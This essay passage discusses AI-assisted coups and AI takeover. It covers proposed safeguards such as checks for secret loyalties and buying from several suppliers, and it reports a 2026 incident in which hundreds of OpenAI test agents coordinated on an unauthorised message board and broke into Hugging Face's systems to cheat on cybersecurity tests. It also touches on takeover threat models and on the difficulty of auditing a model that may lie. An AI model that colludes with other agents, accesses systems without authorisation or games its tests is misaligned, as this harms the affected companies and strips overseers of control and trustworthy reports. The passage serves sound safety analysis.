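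Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, to check models for secret loyalties, and to share access to their best systems among several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, to oversee the leading AI projects more closely, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier hid a loyalty in its product, the army's systems from other suppliers would not share it. AI systems that reliably refused unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide now.

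These measures have drawbacks and gaps. Sharing the strongest systems widely makes a coup harder but gives more people dangerous capabilities, which is why OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A head of state may also be able to rewrite rules that bind everyone else. Buying from several suppliers is probably more reliable, because its protection doesn't depend on any single official or company behaving well.

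### When AI systems are the actor

AI systems might also act together without any person directing them. In Wu's summary, Bostrom argued that all the parts of an AI system could share one goal, so the system could grow without the divided loyalties that slow down large organisations and lead to leaks. If so, an AI system could pursue many projects at once more easily than a government could.

The best evidence that agents can organise themselves comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging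 Face breach*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, and it said afterwards that agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

The agents also divided up work and gave up individual success for the group. Mother Jones's *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective". That agent first tried to delay, then went along with an experiment that would make it fail its own test. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents together pursued goals they could not have reached individually. This fits Bostrom's expectation about loyalty fairly well. About 500 agents on the board did not join the attack, but the totals don't show whether they refused or were busy with something else.

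None of this amounts to dominance. The agents broke in to cheat on cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible to pass. They had no territory or factories, and they ran on OpenAI's computers. To dominate people, an AI system would have to keep its computers running after its owners tried to switch them off, then obtain power, chips and repairs without their help. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can carry out a plan that nobody gave them, which is only an early step toward dominance.

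Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that she was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. Her estimate is a personal judgement, but it is based partly on how fast the agents' abilities are improving, which a single incident can't show.

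Mother Jones also reports that the investigators had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. An auditor looking for the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe would have a harder task, because somebody would have designed those loyalties to escape notice.
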